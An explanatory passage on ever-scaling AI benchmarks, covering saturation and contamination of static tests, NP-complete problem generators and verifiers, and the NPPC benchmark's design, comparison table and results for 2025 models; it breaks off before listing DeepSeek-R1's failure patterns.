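# Ever-scaling benchmarks: AI tests that generate new and harder problems as models improve

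## Why fixed tests stop measuring progress

An ever-scaling benchmark is a program that generates test problems for AI models, makes them harder as the models improve, and checks the answers automatically. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, along with four requirements that cover the complexity of the problems, the supply of new ones, the checking of answers and the range of problem types. They were responding to a problem with the tests that researchers used to compare large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), which one after another stopped measuring progress, some in less than a year.

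A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most benchmarks are static, meaning their questions stay the same once written, whether they are published or kept private. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a static benchmark into prompts, expected outputs, and a function that scores a model's output against the expected one. OpenAI's GSM8K, from 2021, is a typical example. It has 8,500 word problems, written by people, that a bright middle-school student could solve in two to eight steps. *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* (Skuse) reprints one about two schools. The first has a single class of 120 students, the second has two classes, each an eighth that size, and the solver must find the schools' combined capacity. The expected output is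 150, and a model's score is the share of problems on which its final number matches the expected one.

Nobody needs a computer to tell them how many students fit into two imaginary schools. The score matters as a signal of something that no one can observe directly, such as the ability to carry an argument through several steps. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write this as s = q + u, where s is the score, q is the model's real quality and u is the error. The size of the error depends on the questions, because a question helps to compare two models only if one of them is likely to get it right and the other wrong. Esposito and Zhang give each question a discriminating power:

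d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the best current models, and φ is a curve that peaks where the two are equal. Strong models all get a question right when θ is far below c and wrong when it is far above. A test made of questions that are far too hard has a floor effect, with all scores near zero. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how far the question has leaked into training data or become a target that developers optimise for. The formula is a stylised assumption, so it gives no numbers for any real test, but it includes both ways a static benchmark fails. A fixed question has a fixed θ, while c rises over time and z mostly rises too.

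### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer show which is better. Yang and colleagues report that scores on GSM8K, released in 2021, rose from about 35% to 95% within three years. MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, came out the same year, and the best models at the time scored 5% on it. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%, according to Skuse.

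Making the tasks harder has not kept fixed tests useful for much longer. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, consists of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, then writes a change. It passes only if every hidden test succeeds, including some that check the repair and others that check that nothing else broke. Yang and colleagues report that the best scores rose from 7.0% to 64.6% in eight months.

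In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned version of SWE-bench. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 were kept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of them in October 2024 and Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% in July 2026, according to Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. GPT-5.6 Sol had a score of 96.2% that month, four tasks behind Claude Opus 5, and a rerun could plausibly reverse their order. Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE, a language-understanding test from the BERT era, stayed useful for about two years and the general-knowledge exam MMLU for roughly four, and expects SWE-bench Verified to last about two.

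Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, still left models some room to improve in mid-2026. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, they reported a top score of 8% on the full set. A June table from R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 64.5% with tools (software the model may call while it works). The same model scored 59.0% without tools, so they probably explain only a little of the increase.

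The history of SWE-bench Verified gives reason to doubt that a score near the ceiling shows mastery of the tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI described an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

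The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge should have stalled near 84%. The best score when OpenAI wrote was consistent with that limit, at 80.9% after a gain of only six points in half a year. In July, however, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%. If the test run covered the full set, that score leaves 15 tasks unsolved, so the model passed at least 67 of the tasks that the engineers had marked as flawed. Perhaps the engineers were too pessimistic, and a strong model can guess an unstated requirement from the conventions of the surrounding code. The model may also have seen the answers before.

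### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Exact contamination means that the same text occurs in both, as when the training data and the test each contain the request "Write a Python function to check if a number is prime". Syntactic contamination means that the two differ only in form, such as in spacing, synonyms, light paraphrase or added text. In their example, the test puts a sentence before that same request, telling the model that it is a helpful assistant for Python. Chen and colleagues count syntactic contamination as contamination, but researchers disagree about whether it should count, since it is hard to tell a recalled answer from a reasoned one.

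Developers gather training text from the public web, where static benchmarks are usually published, so some overlap is almost unavoidable. OpenAI looked for this overlap in SWE-bench Verified. Its researchers had GPT-5 question three other models, each from a different company, for up to 15 turns per task, trying different approaches to see how much of the task they could reproduce. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of the problem text and the human-written fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2's written reasoning also contained evidence of overlap. While solving a task whose tests require a parameter that the description does not, it linked the parameter to a particular release of the software, a fact found in the published release notes.

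Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix or exact wording for at least some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count, so its evidence doesn't show how many points of a given score come from earlier exposure to the tasks. The company nevertheless stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

SWE-bench Pro, the set of longer coding tasks that OpenAI recommended as a replacement, did not last either. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks had the opposite fault from those in the first audit, with tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

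Creators of static benchmarks can defend them against contamination, but each defence has a weakness. They can plant a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets model developers recognise the test and filter it out of training data, but this depends on the developers' goodwill. They can encrypt the questions, which works until someone leaks the key. They can also withhold the answers, but then outsiders can't verify a score. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that no one publish a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaned subset. This would make a contaminated test easier to recognise, but it would not make the questions newer or harder.

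### Problems from a program

A different response is to write a program, called a generator, that produces the questions. Suppose the task is to pick, from a list of whole numbers, some that add up to a given total. The generator takes a difficulty parameter, here the length of the list, and a seed, a number that starts its random choices. With length 5 and seed 7, it might draw the numbers 3, 9, 14, 17 and 26, choose 3, 9 and 17 as a hidden solution, and print their total, 29. The list and the total form one instance, a concrete problem for a model to solve. Running the same code with the same length and seed gives this instance again. Changing the seed to 8 gives a different one, and changing the length to 50 gives a longer one.

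A second program, the verifier, decides whether a proposed answer is correct. If a model answers "3, 9 and 17", the verifier checks that the numbers are on the list and add up to 29. It also accepts "3 and 26", because those make 29 too. The verifier doesn't need an answer key. The generator starts from a solution of its own (a planted solution) only to make sure that at least one exists.

Generating questions automatically does not by itself prevent saturation. Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset of 2019 contained well over 100 million automatically generated questions, yet Skuse reports that models' scores rose from about 35% on its release to above 90% in 2023. The questions were varied, but a bright schoolchild could still answer them, so θ in Esposito and Zhang's formula had not changed. To remain useful as models improve, a generator needs a kind of problem that its operators can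 keep making harder while the verifier can still check the answers. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require as they grow, has a large family of candidates.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

Complexity theorists mostly work with decision problems, whose answer is yes or no. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Checking whether a number is prime and checking whether a map has a route shorter than a given length are both in P. If the steps grow as n², doubling the input length quadruples the number of steps, which computers handle well.

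A problem is in the class NP if every instance whose answer is "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a verifier confirm the answer in polynomial time. The certificate is usually just the solution. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", after an idealised machine that could guess the certificate and then check it. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

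The standard example is 3SAT. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or", and each part is a variable or its negation. The task is to give every variable the value true or false so that every clause has at least one true part. Take three variables, A, B and C, and these four clauses:

1. A or B or C
2. A or not-B or C
3. not-A or B or C
4. not-A or not-B or not-C

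Setting all three variables to true satisfies the first three clauses but fails the fourth. Setting A to true, B to false and C to true satisfies all four. Clauses 1 and 2 hold because A is true, clause 3 because C is true, and clause 4 because B is false. This assignment is a certificate, and checking it took one pass down the list.

Finding it was also easy, because three variables allow only eight assignments and each of these clauses rules out exactly one, so four remain. But every extra variable doubles the number of assignments. Thirty variables allow about a billion, and for 300 the number of assignments has 91 digits. A verifier given one assignment for a formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses still has to check at most 3,600 parts. Good solving programs do much better than trying every assignment, and they solve many large formulas quickly, but no known method is fast on all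 of them.

The definition of NP requires a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". Adding the other four possible clauses on A, B and C to the list leaves the formula with no solution, because the eight clauses together rule out all eight assignments. With three variables, a reader can confirm this by checking each case. For large formulas, no one knows of a kind of short certificate that would always prove that there is no solution.

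3SAT is also NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that an algorithm can convert any instance of any other NP problem into a 3SAT formula in polynomial time. The formula has a solution exactly when the original instance does. One could rewrite the number puzzle above as a much longer list of clauses, for example. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved the first result of this kind, for the version in which clauses may have any length, and other researchers then extended it to 3SAT and many other problems by building conversions between them. A fast general method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast general method for every problem in NP. NP-completeness describes a problem as a whole, so individual instances can still be easy to solve, as the four-clause formula above is.

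The P versus NP question is whether such a fast method exists. After decades of work, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time, though the method might be too slow to use in practice.

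## What makes a benchmark ever-scaling

In an ever-scaling benchmark, the generator produces the instance G(ℓ, s) from difficulty level ℓ and seed s, and the verifier returns V(x, a), which is true or false, for answer a to instance x. In the number puzzle above, G(5, 7) is the five-number list with the total 29, and V returns true for "3 and 26". A model's success rate p(ℓ) is the share of instances at level ℓ, over many seeds, for which V returns true for the model's answer. Yang and colleagues' four requirements are mostly conditions on G and V.

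One requirement, called scaling over complexity, is meant to prevent saturation. When models solve the problems at one level, the generator must be able to produce harder ones. So for every model there must be a level ℓ at which its success rate, p(ℓ), falls well below 1. The rate must also fall gradually enough that some levels separate the strong models. If the problems jumped from trivial to hopeless, those models would all get similar scores.

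Scaling over instance is the defence against memorisation. Yang and colleagues ask for "infinite unique instances, even at the same complexity level". No generator can literally do this, because a problem of fixed size has a finite number of instances. If the number puzzle draws five different numbers no larger than 30, there are 142,506 possible lists with up to 31 totals each, which makes up to about 4.4 million instances. A developer could store them all with their solutions. With 50 different numbers up to 1,000, there are about 10⁸⁵ lists. The workable requirement is that, at every level in use, there are vastly more possible instances than a model could have trained on.

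Scaling over oversight means that V needs no human help at any level and that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the instance. The name comes from "scalable oversight", a term in AI safety for supervising systems whose work people struggle to check themselves. Problems in NP meet this condition as long as the model provides a certificate. Yang and colleagues therefore ask for the solution itself rather than a "yes" or "no", which a model can guess.

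The last requirement is scaling over coverage. The problems should matter in practice, so that progress on the benchmark indicates progress on real tasks such as planning delivery routes. This requirement can't be stated as a condition on a single G and V. Meeting it takes a family of generators and verifiers, plus someone's judgement about which problems matter. Yang and colleagues did make their own family easy to extend. A new problem needs two functions, one to generate and one to verify, and a list of difficulty settings.

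In the first version of their paper, a benchmark had to be "uncrushable" (complexity), "unhackable" (instance), auto-verifiable and general. The published explanation of the requirements keeps only the "scaling over" names, which are better because they describe what the program can generate, whereas "uncrushable" is a prediction about every future model. In the published conclusion, Yang and colleagues still take scores below 10% at the hardest settings as confirmation of the benchmark's "uncrushable nature", though the ten models they tested were those of early 2025. In the same version, they warn that developers could optimise a model for the benchmark without improving its reasoning elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with "unhackable".

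### Other tests that change

Many benchmarks change over time without being ever-scaling. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, for example, rely on people to keep writing new questions. According to Chen and colleagues, LiveBench draws on recent sources such as mathematics competitions from the past 12 months, and LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming-contest sites such as LeetCode. Questions written after a model's training ended should not be in its training data, although competitions sometimes reuse old problems. These benchmarks partly meet the instance and coverage requirements, and they meet the oversight requirement wherever a program can check the answers. They don't meet the complexity requirement, because contest organisers choose the difficulty.

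An easier approach is to rewrite existing questions with new names and numbers. GSM-Symbolic does this with templates whose blanks a program fills at random. In the problem about two schools, N would replace the 120 students. The answer is always 1.25N, so with 96 students it is 120. Such a test can generate many problems and check the answers automatically, and it covers the same material as the original questions. But every version takes the same steps to solve, so changing the numbers doesn't make the problems more complex.

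People can also write questions to defeat current models, and write new ones when better models arrive. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) cites Dynabench as a benchmark that used this method to avoid saturation. The difficulty rises with the models, but people have to write and check each question, so the method fails on oversight and produces instances slowly. Its coverage depends on what the writers choose to ask.

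Murphy's own benchmark lets the opponents set the difficulty. Seven models with anonymous labels play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private conversation, all of them argue publicly for their own survival, and a vote removes one. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain. To rank the models, Murphy gives each a skill λ and assumes that

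P(i wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

where the sum runs over all players in the game. In 999 games among 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex with 2.86. Against six opponents of skill 1, the value Murphy's method assumes for a model before it has played, GPT-5.5 would win 48% of games. It actually won 68 of 152, or 45%, where pure chance would give 14%.

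The design does well on complexity and instance because a stronger model can always enter and beat the leader, and no two games are alike. Murphy acknowledges that it could still saturate if new models stopped getting better at the game and the leaders merely traded wins. Oversight is a bigger problem because the automatic scoring relies on votes by other models, with no correct answer for a verifier to confirm. Those voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own company, even though the players' names were hidden. A model's score therefore depends partly on which other models are in the pool, and the formula for P does not account for this. Coverage is also narrow, since the benchmark consists of one game of persuasion.

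Adaptive tests are the easiest to mistake for ever-scaling ones, because they also respond to the test-taker's performance. The GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools, saves time by selecting questions from a fixed bank according to the candidate's earlier answers. Once a model can answer the hardest question in the bank, the test cannot get harder, and a leak of the bank would contaminate it. An adaptive test can meet the requirements on oversight and coverage, but not those on complexity and instance. The selection method would work just as well with a generator in place of the bank.

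### The comparison table

Yang and colleagues compare their benchmark with five others. The closest forerunner is *NPHardEval* (Fan, Hua and colleagues, 2024), a set of 900 algorithmic questions that its creators planned to replace every month. The longer preprint of *NPHardEval* (2023) describes nine tasks: three in P, three NP-complete and three NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but its solutions need not be quick to check. Each task has ten difficulty levels. One task is to colour the nodes of a graph (a network of points, called nodes, joined by edges) so that no two neighbours match. Its levels run from 6 nodes and 6 edges to 15 nodes and 24 edges.

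The other four are more varied. *ZebraLogic* (2025) introduced 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of more than 100 generators with matching verifiers, released mainly as training material. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) collects Sudokus with unusual extra rules. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of visual grid puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Yang and colleagues gave the following ratings.

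| Benchmark | Complexity | Instance | Oversight | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPHardEval | no | no | yes | no |
| ZebraLogic | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reasoning Gym | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sudoku-Bench | no | yes | yes | no |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | no | no | no | no |
| Yang and colleagues' own | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Several of these ratings look wrong. NPHardEval gets a "no" on complexity and instance because its published question set is finite and changes only at intervals, but its code can generate new questions of any size. Fan and colleagues used that code to make levels 11 to 20 for an experiment. ZebraLogic is also a fixed set, yet it gets a "yes" on complexity because its puzzles are adjustable. By the same standard, NPHardEval should get a "yes" on complexity too.

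The table marks NPHardEval "yes" on oversight, but in the surrounding text Yang and colleagues argue that it cannot scale over oversight because its problems are NP-hard. The text is closer to the truth, because some of the questions ask for the shortest route through a set of cities. To confirm that a route is the shortest, a verifier must rule out every shorter one, and no known method for this stays fast as the number of cities grows.

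The experiment with levels 11 to 20 was an early test of whether new questions protect a benchmark from models trained on its older versions. Fan and colleagues trained three small open models on only the questions and answers from one to five past versions, then scored them by weighted accuracy, which counts harder levels more. On shortest-path questions, Qwen-14b's score rose from 0.018 to 0.404 at levels 1 to 10 but fell from 0.135 to 0.105 at levels 11 to 20. The training therefore helped with new questions at the familiar levels but not with larger ones.

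Training made the models worse on the NP-complete tasks, and Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that such problems are hard to learn from answers alone. On yes-or-no questions about graph colouring at levels 1 to 10, Qwen-14b fell from 0.560 to exactly zero after one round of training, and Mistral-7b fell from 0.580 to zero. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the models had probably stopped giving readable answers or learned to repeat a wrong one. The result is therefore weak evidence that NP-complete problems are hard to learn through this kind of training.

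Reasoning Gym's "no" on complexity is the hardest to defend. Yang and colleagues give it because, they say, the library does not focus on NP-complete problems or on scaling complexity, but that describes the library's emphasis rather than its abilities. Stojanovski and colleagues list adjustable difficulty among their three design principles, with parameters such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. When they switched from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 71.9% on code tasks and 33.8% on graph tasks.

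Yang and colleagues could have made a better case by pointing to one of Reasoning Gym's simpler tasks, spelling words backwards. A model that is allowed to run code can do this for a word of any length, so longer words would not keep the task useful for long. DyVal, an earlier benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, has the same weakness. It generates a random graph of linked calculations, with more nodes and edges for harder questions, and the model must give the final value. A short program can compute that value for a graph of any size. But Reasoning Gym also contains zebra puzzles and Sudoku, which Yang and colleagues count among the NP problems, so it would be fairer to rate the library task by task. Its "yes" on coverage is, if anything, generous, because Yang and colleagues want real-world problems "rather than some puzzles", and puzzles and games make up a good part of the library.

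The "yes" for Sudoku-Bench on instance seems to be a plain mistake. Yang and colleagues credit it with 2,765 "procedurally generated instances". Seely and colleagues describe a core set of 100 selected puzzles, another 100 that the puzzle company Nikoli made by hand, and 2,565 that the hosts of a YouTube channel had solved on camera. These add up to 2,765, but they come from human puzzle-setters, and LiveBench also relies on people for its supply. One puzzle site had more than 27,000 variants by May 2025, so the supply is large. Difficulty varies widely within the core set, where a version of o3-mini solved 73.3% of the 4×4 grids and 2.9% of the 9×9 ones in a single response. But someone has to invent any puzzle harder than the hardest of these.

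The row of "no"s for ARC-AGI-1 and 2 is mostly fair, since people curated all of the puzzles. The rating on oversight is harsh, because a program can compare a model's grid with the stored answer. Their successor, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. Its designers object to the ever-scaling approach, and its guidelines treat any game "centered on a single mechanic that scaled in size or difficulty" as an "anti-pattern". Each game must differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, and a person must be able to finish it in about 20 minutes. This limits the number of games, which *Schema* (2026) puts at 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

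People disagree about what a test should measure. A larger 3SAT formula tests how far a model can carry a familiar kind of reasoning, while a new game tests whether it can work out unfamiliar rules. An ever-scaling benchmark can keep generating larger problems, but someone has to write a new generator to produce a new kind.

### Criteria the four requirements leave out

In their survey, Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for dynamic benchmarks, whose questions change between evaluations. Three add little here: scalability (how many questions a method produces per unit of cost), diversity (how much the versions differ) and interpretability (whether people can follow how the questions were produced). The other three, correctness, collision and stable complexity, go further than the requirements of Yang and colleagues.

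Correctness is the average agreement between the benchmark's expected answers and the true ones. Scaling over oversight is not enough, because a fast verifier can still have a bug that makes its verdicts wrong. Chen and colleagues cite LatestEval, a reading test that a language model generates from recent texts. Human reviewers found that about 10% of its questions were unanswerable or unfaithful to the source.

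Collision puts a number on the requirement for fresh instances. For two versions of a test, Dᵢ and Dⱼ, the collision rate is the average of

|Dᵢ ∩ Dⱼ| / |D|

where D is the original question set. A pure generator has no original set, so the sensible denominator is the size of one generated version. Suppose the small number puzzle has 4.4 million equally likely instances. Two tests of 1,000 questions would then share about 0.02% of them, which sounds safe. But a developer who generated 10 million instances for training would have covered about 90% of all the possible questions. A low collision rate between two tests is therefore no guarantee against contamination, and the size of the whole pool matters more.

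NPHardEval does better by these criteria than in the comparison table. Chen and colleagues give it at least partial credit on all six, including collision, but give LiveBench none on scalability, collision, stable complexity or diversity.

Stable complexity matters most for comparing models, because two models tested with different seeds face different problems. Chen and colleagues measure it as Var(Ψ(Dᵢ)), the variance of some complexity measure Ψ across versions of the test. For an ever-scaling benchmark, the variance should be measured across seeds at a fixed difficulty level, so that deliberate increases in difficulty don't count as instability. The result still depends on how well Ψ captures difficulty. If Ψ is the length of the list in the number puzzle, the variance across lists of 50 numbers is zero, although some may be far easier to solve than others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge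 that existing complexity measures often work in only one domain.

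## The benchmark of NP-complete problems that introduced the idea

Yang and colleagues released the Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge (NPPC), the last row of the comparison table, in April 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026. NPPC consists of three programs. The first, npgym, generates instances of 25 NP-complete problems and verifies the answers. The second, npsolver, writes the prompts and collects the models' responses, and the third, npeval, calculates scores and error counts from the verification results.

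### Why NP-complete problems

Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems by ruling out the alternatives. A model that can run code can solve a problem in P by implementing the known fast algorithm, however large the instance. For NP-hard problems outside NP, a verifier may have no fast way to check the answers. NP-complete problems have no known fast algorithm, but their answers can be checked quickly.

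The argument against using problems in P depends on models having tools, and the NPPC experiment allowed none. A model that has to work everything out in text will also fail on a large enough problem in P, so choosing NP-complete problems instead matters mainly for testing models that can run code. Yang and colleagues expect NPPC to remain useful for testing those models too, since no tool solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

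Some of the 25 problems are better known as searches for the best possible answer, such as the shortest route through a set of cities. In NPPC, the model must instead meet a target, such as a route no longer than a given length, which the verifier can check by just adding up the distances.

In theory 3SAT alone would be enough, because any of the other problems can be converted into it. Yang and colleagues object that conversion makes instances much larger and hides features that a good solver would use, such as the layout of a map. They overstate the growth when they write that converting a route problem adds an exponential number of variables and clauses. If every conversion did that, 3SAT would not count as NP-complete, since the definition requires conversion in polynomial time. The growth is still considerable. The textbook conversion from 3SAT to vertex cover, another of the 25 problems,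 creates two nodes for each variable and three for each clause. A formula with 80 variables and 80 clauses becomes a graph of 400 nodes, ten times the size of NPPC's vertex cover graphs at level 10.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence that the form of a problem affects language models' answers. The experiment converted logic formulas into vertex cover instances and asked models whether each version had a solution. Across all the models, the predictions for the two forms matched in 75.3% of cases. When they differed, the prediction for the formula was correct 73% of the time. Part of that advantage may come from the converted instances being larger. Either way, a score on 3SAT is a poor guide to how a model would do on the same problem in another form.

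NPPC has 12 core problems, which Yang and colleagues used in their experiment.

| Core problem | What the model must find |
|---|---|
| 3SAT | True or false values that satisfy every clause |
| Vertex cover | A set of nodes, of a given size, that touches every edge of a graph |
| 3-dimensional matching | Triples from a list that together use every element exactly once |
| Travelling salesman | A round trip through all the cities within a given length |
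| Hamiltonian cycle | A loop that follows the edges of a graph and visits every node once |
| Graph 3-colourability | A colouring in three colours with no two neighbours alike |
| Bin packing | A way to fit all the items into a given number of bins |
| Maximum leaf spanning tree | Links that join all the nodes without loops and leave enough end points |
| Quadratic Diophantine equations | Whole numbers x and y for which ax² + by = c |
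| Minimum sum of squares | Groups of numbers whose squared totals add up to no more than a limit |
| Shortest common superstring | A string within a given length that contains every string on a list |
| Bandwidth | An order for the nodes that keeps neighbours close together |

The other 13 form an extension set. One of them is subset sum, the number puzzle used as an example earlier. The rest are clique, independent set, dominating set, set splitting, set packing, exact cover by 3-sets, minimum cover, partition, hitting string, quadratic congruences, betweenness and clustering.

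### From parameters to verdict

Each problem has a `generate_instance` function, which takes the difficulty parameters, and a `verify_solution` function. Level 1 of vertex cover has 4 nodes and a cover of 2 nodes. The generator might use these settings to produce nodes numbered 0 to 3 and the edges 0–1, 0–2, 1–2 and 2–3. It builds every instance to have at least one solution.

The program npsolver then writes a prompt, using the same format for all 25 problems. The prompt contains a brief definition of the problem, one solved example, the new instance and an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard text format for data. It includes no advice on how to solve the problem.

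Suppose the model reasons and then answers `{"solution": [0, 2]}`. npsolver finds this line with a text search and passes the list to the verifier, which finds that each of the four edges touches node 0 or node 2 and returns true. It would also accept nodes 1 and 2. Neither node 0 nor node 1 touches the edge 2–3, so if the model had chosen those two, the verifier would have returned false with a reason. If npsolver can't find a readable answer, it records a JSON error.

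A yes-or-no version of this test would be useless, because every instance has a solution and the answer would always be "yes". Asking for the solution makes guessing much harder, except at the lowest level. In the example, two of the six possible pairs are correct, so a random pair passes a third of the time. At level 10, the model must pick 20 of 40 nodes, and there are about 138 billion ways to do that.

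Yang and colleagues publish about ten levels for each problem, and as many as 16 for minimum cover. In 3SAT, level 1 has 5 variables and 5 clauses, level 5 has 30 of each, and level 10 has 80. The number of possible assignments rises from 32 to about 10²⁴, although formulas with so few clauses per variable are easy for ordinary solving programs. Vertex cover grows from 4 nodes with a cover of 2 to 40 nodes with a cover of 20.

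### The experiment

Yang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. Eight ran on their developers' servers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other two, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, are smaller models that the researchers ran themselves. Each model attempted 30 instances for each of three seeds at every level of the 12 core problems, 10,800 in total.

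The published scores are interquartile means, the averages of the middle half of the results. The intervals around them come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies.

Neither method adds much when a score is based on only three seeds. Three results are too few to discard a quarter from each end, and the published scores match plain averages. The bootstrap can draw three results from three in only 27 ways, one of which picks the lowest result all three times. That draw has a 3.7% chance, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the worst seed to the best.

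The intervals show some odd results. QwQ-32B scored 33% at level 5 of 3-dimensional matching, with an interval from 7% to 83%, which fits three seeds with 2, 3 and 25 correct answers out of 30 each. Chance differences between the instances can hardly explain such a gap, so something else probably differed between the runs.

### Results

Averaged over all problems and levels, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62%, o3-mini 51% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4o scored 24%, and GPT-4o-mini came last with 14%. Newer versions did better than the ones they replaced. The older o1-mini had scored 34%, and DeepSeek-V3 improved from 33% to 43% with its March 2025 update. Scores on 3SAT and vertex cover fell as the instances grew.

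| Problem and level | Size | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT, level 1 | 5 variables, 5 clauses | 100% | 93% | 100% | 94% |
| 3SAT, level 5 | 30 variables, 30 clauses | 97% | 82% | 36% | 9% |
| 3SAT, level 8 | 60 variables, 60 clauses | 64% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| 3SAT, level 10 | 80 variables, 80 clauses | 13% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Vertex cover, level 1 | 4 nodes, cover of 2 | 100% | 82% | 100% | 96% |
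| Vertex cover, level 5 | 20 nodes, cover of 10 | 91% | 59% | 53% | 1% |
| Vertex cover, level 8 | 32 nodes, cover of 16 | 18% | 13% | 26% | 0% |
| Vertex cover, level 10 | 40 nodes, cover of 20 | 6% | 7% | 4% | 0% |

At level 10, 108 of the 120 scores (ten models on 12 problems) were 10% or lower. The paper's conclusion that NPPC reduces all models to below 10% is therefore nearly right. But Yang and colleagues had adjusted the levels after trials with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so that success would fall from above 90% at level 1 to below 10% at level 10. o3-mini, which was not used in those trials, got seven of the 12 scores above 10%. Its best score at level 10 was 29%, on graph colouring.

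The models' ranking also depends on the level. At level 1, DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly everything, while o3-mini averaged 82%. At level 10, o3-mini averaged 14% and DeepSeek-R1 only 5%. An average over ten levels hides this change, and averaging over different levels could have put o3-mini first.

Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 performed best on seven of the 12 problems. In a plain average over the levels, it comes first on six, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead by less than a percentage point on the travelling salesman problem. Claude also leads on superstring, minimum sum of squares and maximum leaf spanning tree, and o3-mini leads on graph colouring and the Diophantine equations.

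Superstring is the largest exception to the general decline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 51% at level 4, 88% at level 8 and 74% at level 10, where no other model exceeded 13%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Claude's skill with long inputs, as the prompts at level 10 run to more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They chose not to add harder levels because the other models were already scoring near the bottom. This was the one case in their experiment that clearly called for scaling the benchmark, but they did not test whether a higher level would have lowered Claude's score.

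Bandwidth barely separates the models, which is a different weakness. GPT-4o-mini averaged 58% and DeepSeek-R1 65%, whereas on graph colouring they averaged 6% and 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest that none of the models had good knowledge of the bandwidth problem, but that doesn't fit GPT-4o-mini's scores of at least 94% on each of the first three levels. Perhaps so many orders are acceptable at those levels that a rough guess is enough. At the top level, where every model scored between 2% and 8%, there may be so few that even the strongest models rarely find one.

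### How the models failed

On 3SAT, DeepSeek-R1 typically used 10,000 to 20,000 tokens to reach a correct answer, and GPT-4o fewer than 2,000. Yang and colleagues report that, across the benchmark, token use by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first rises and then falls as problems get harder. They also counted "aha moments" in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, identified by phrases like "wait". The number rose and then fell on superstring, bin packing and the travelling salesman problem, but kept rising on 3-dimensional matching and stayed roughly level on 3SAT.

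One plausible reason for the fall is that the models give up. Yang and colleagues read through DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts and describe four patterns, which they illustrate with examples rather than counts:

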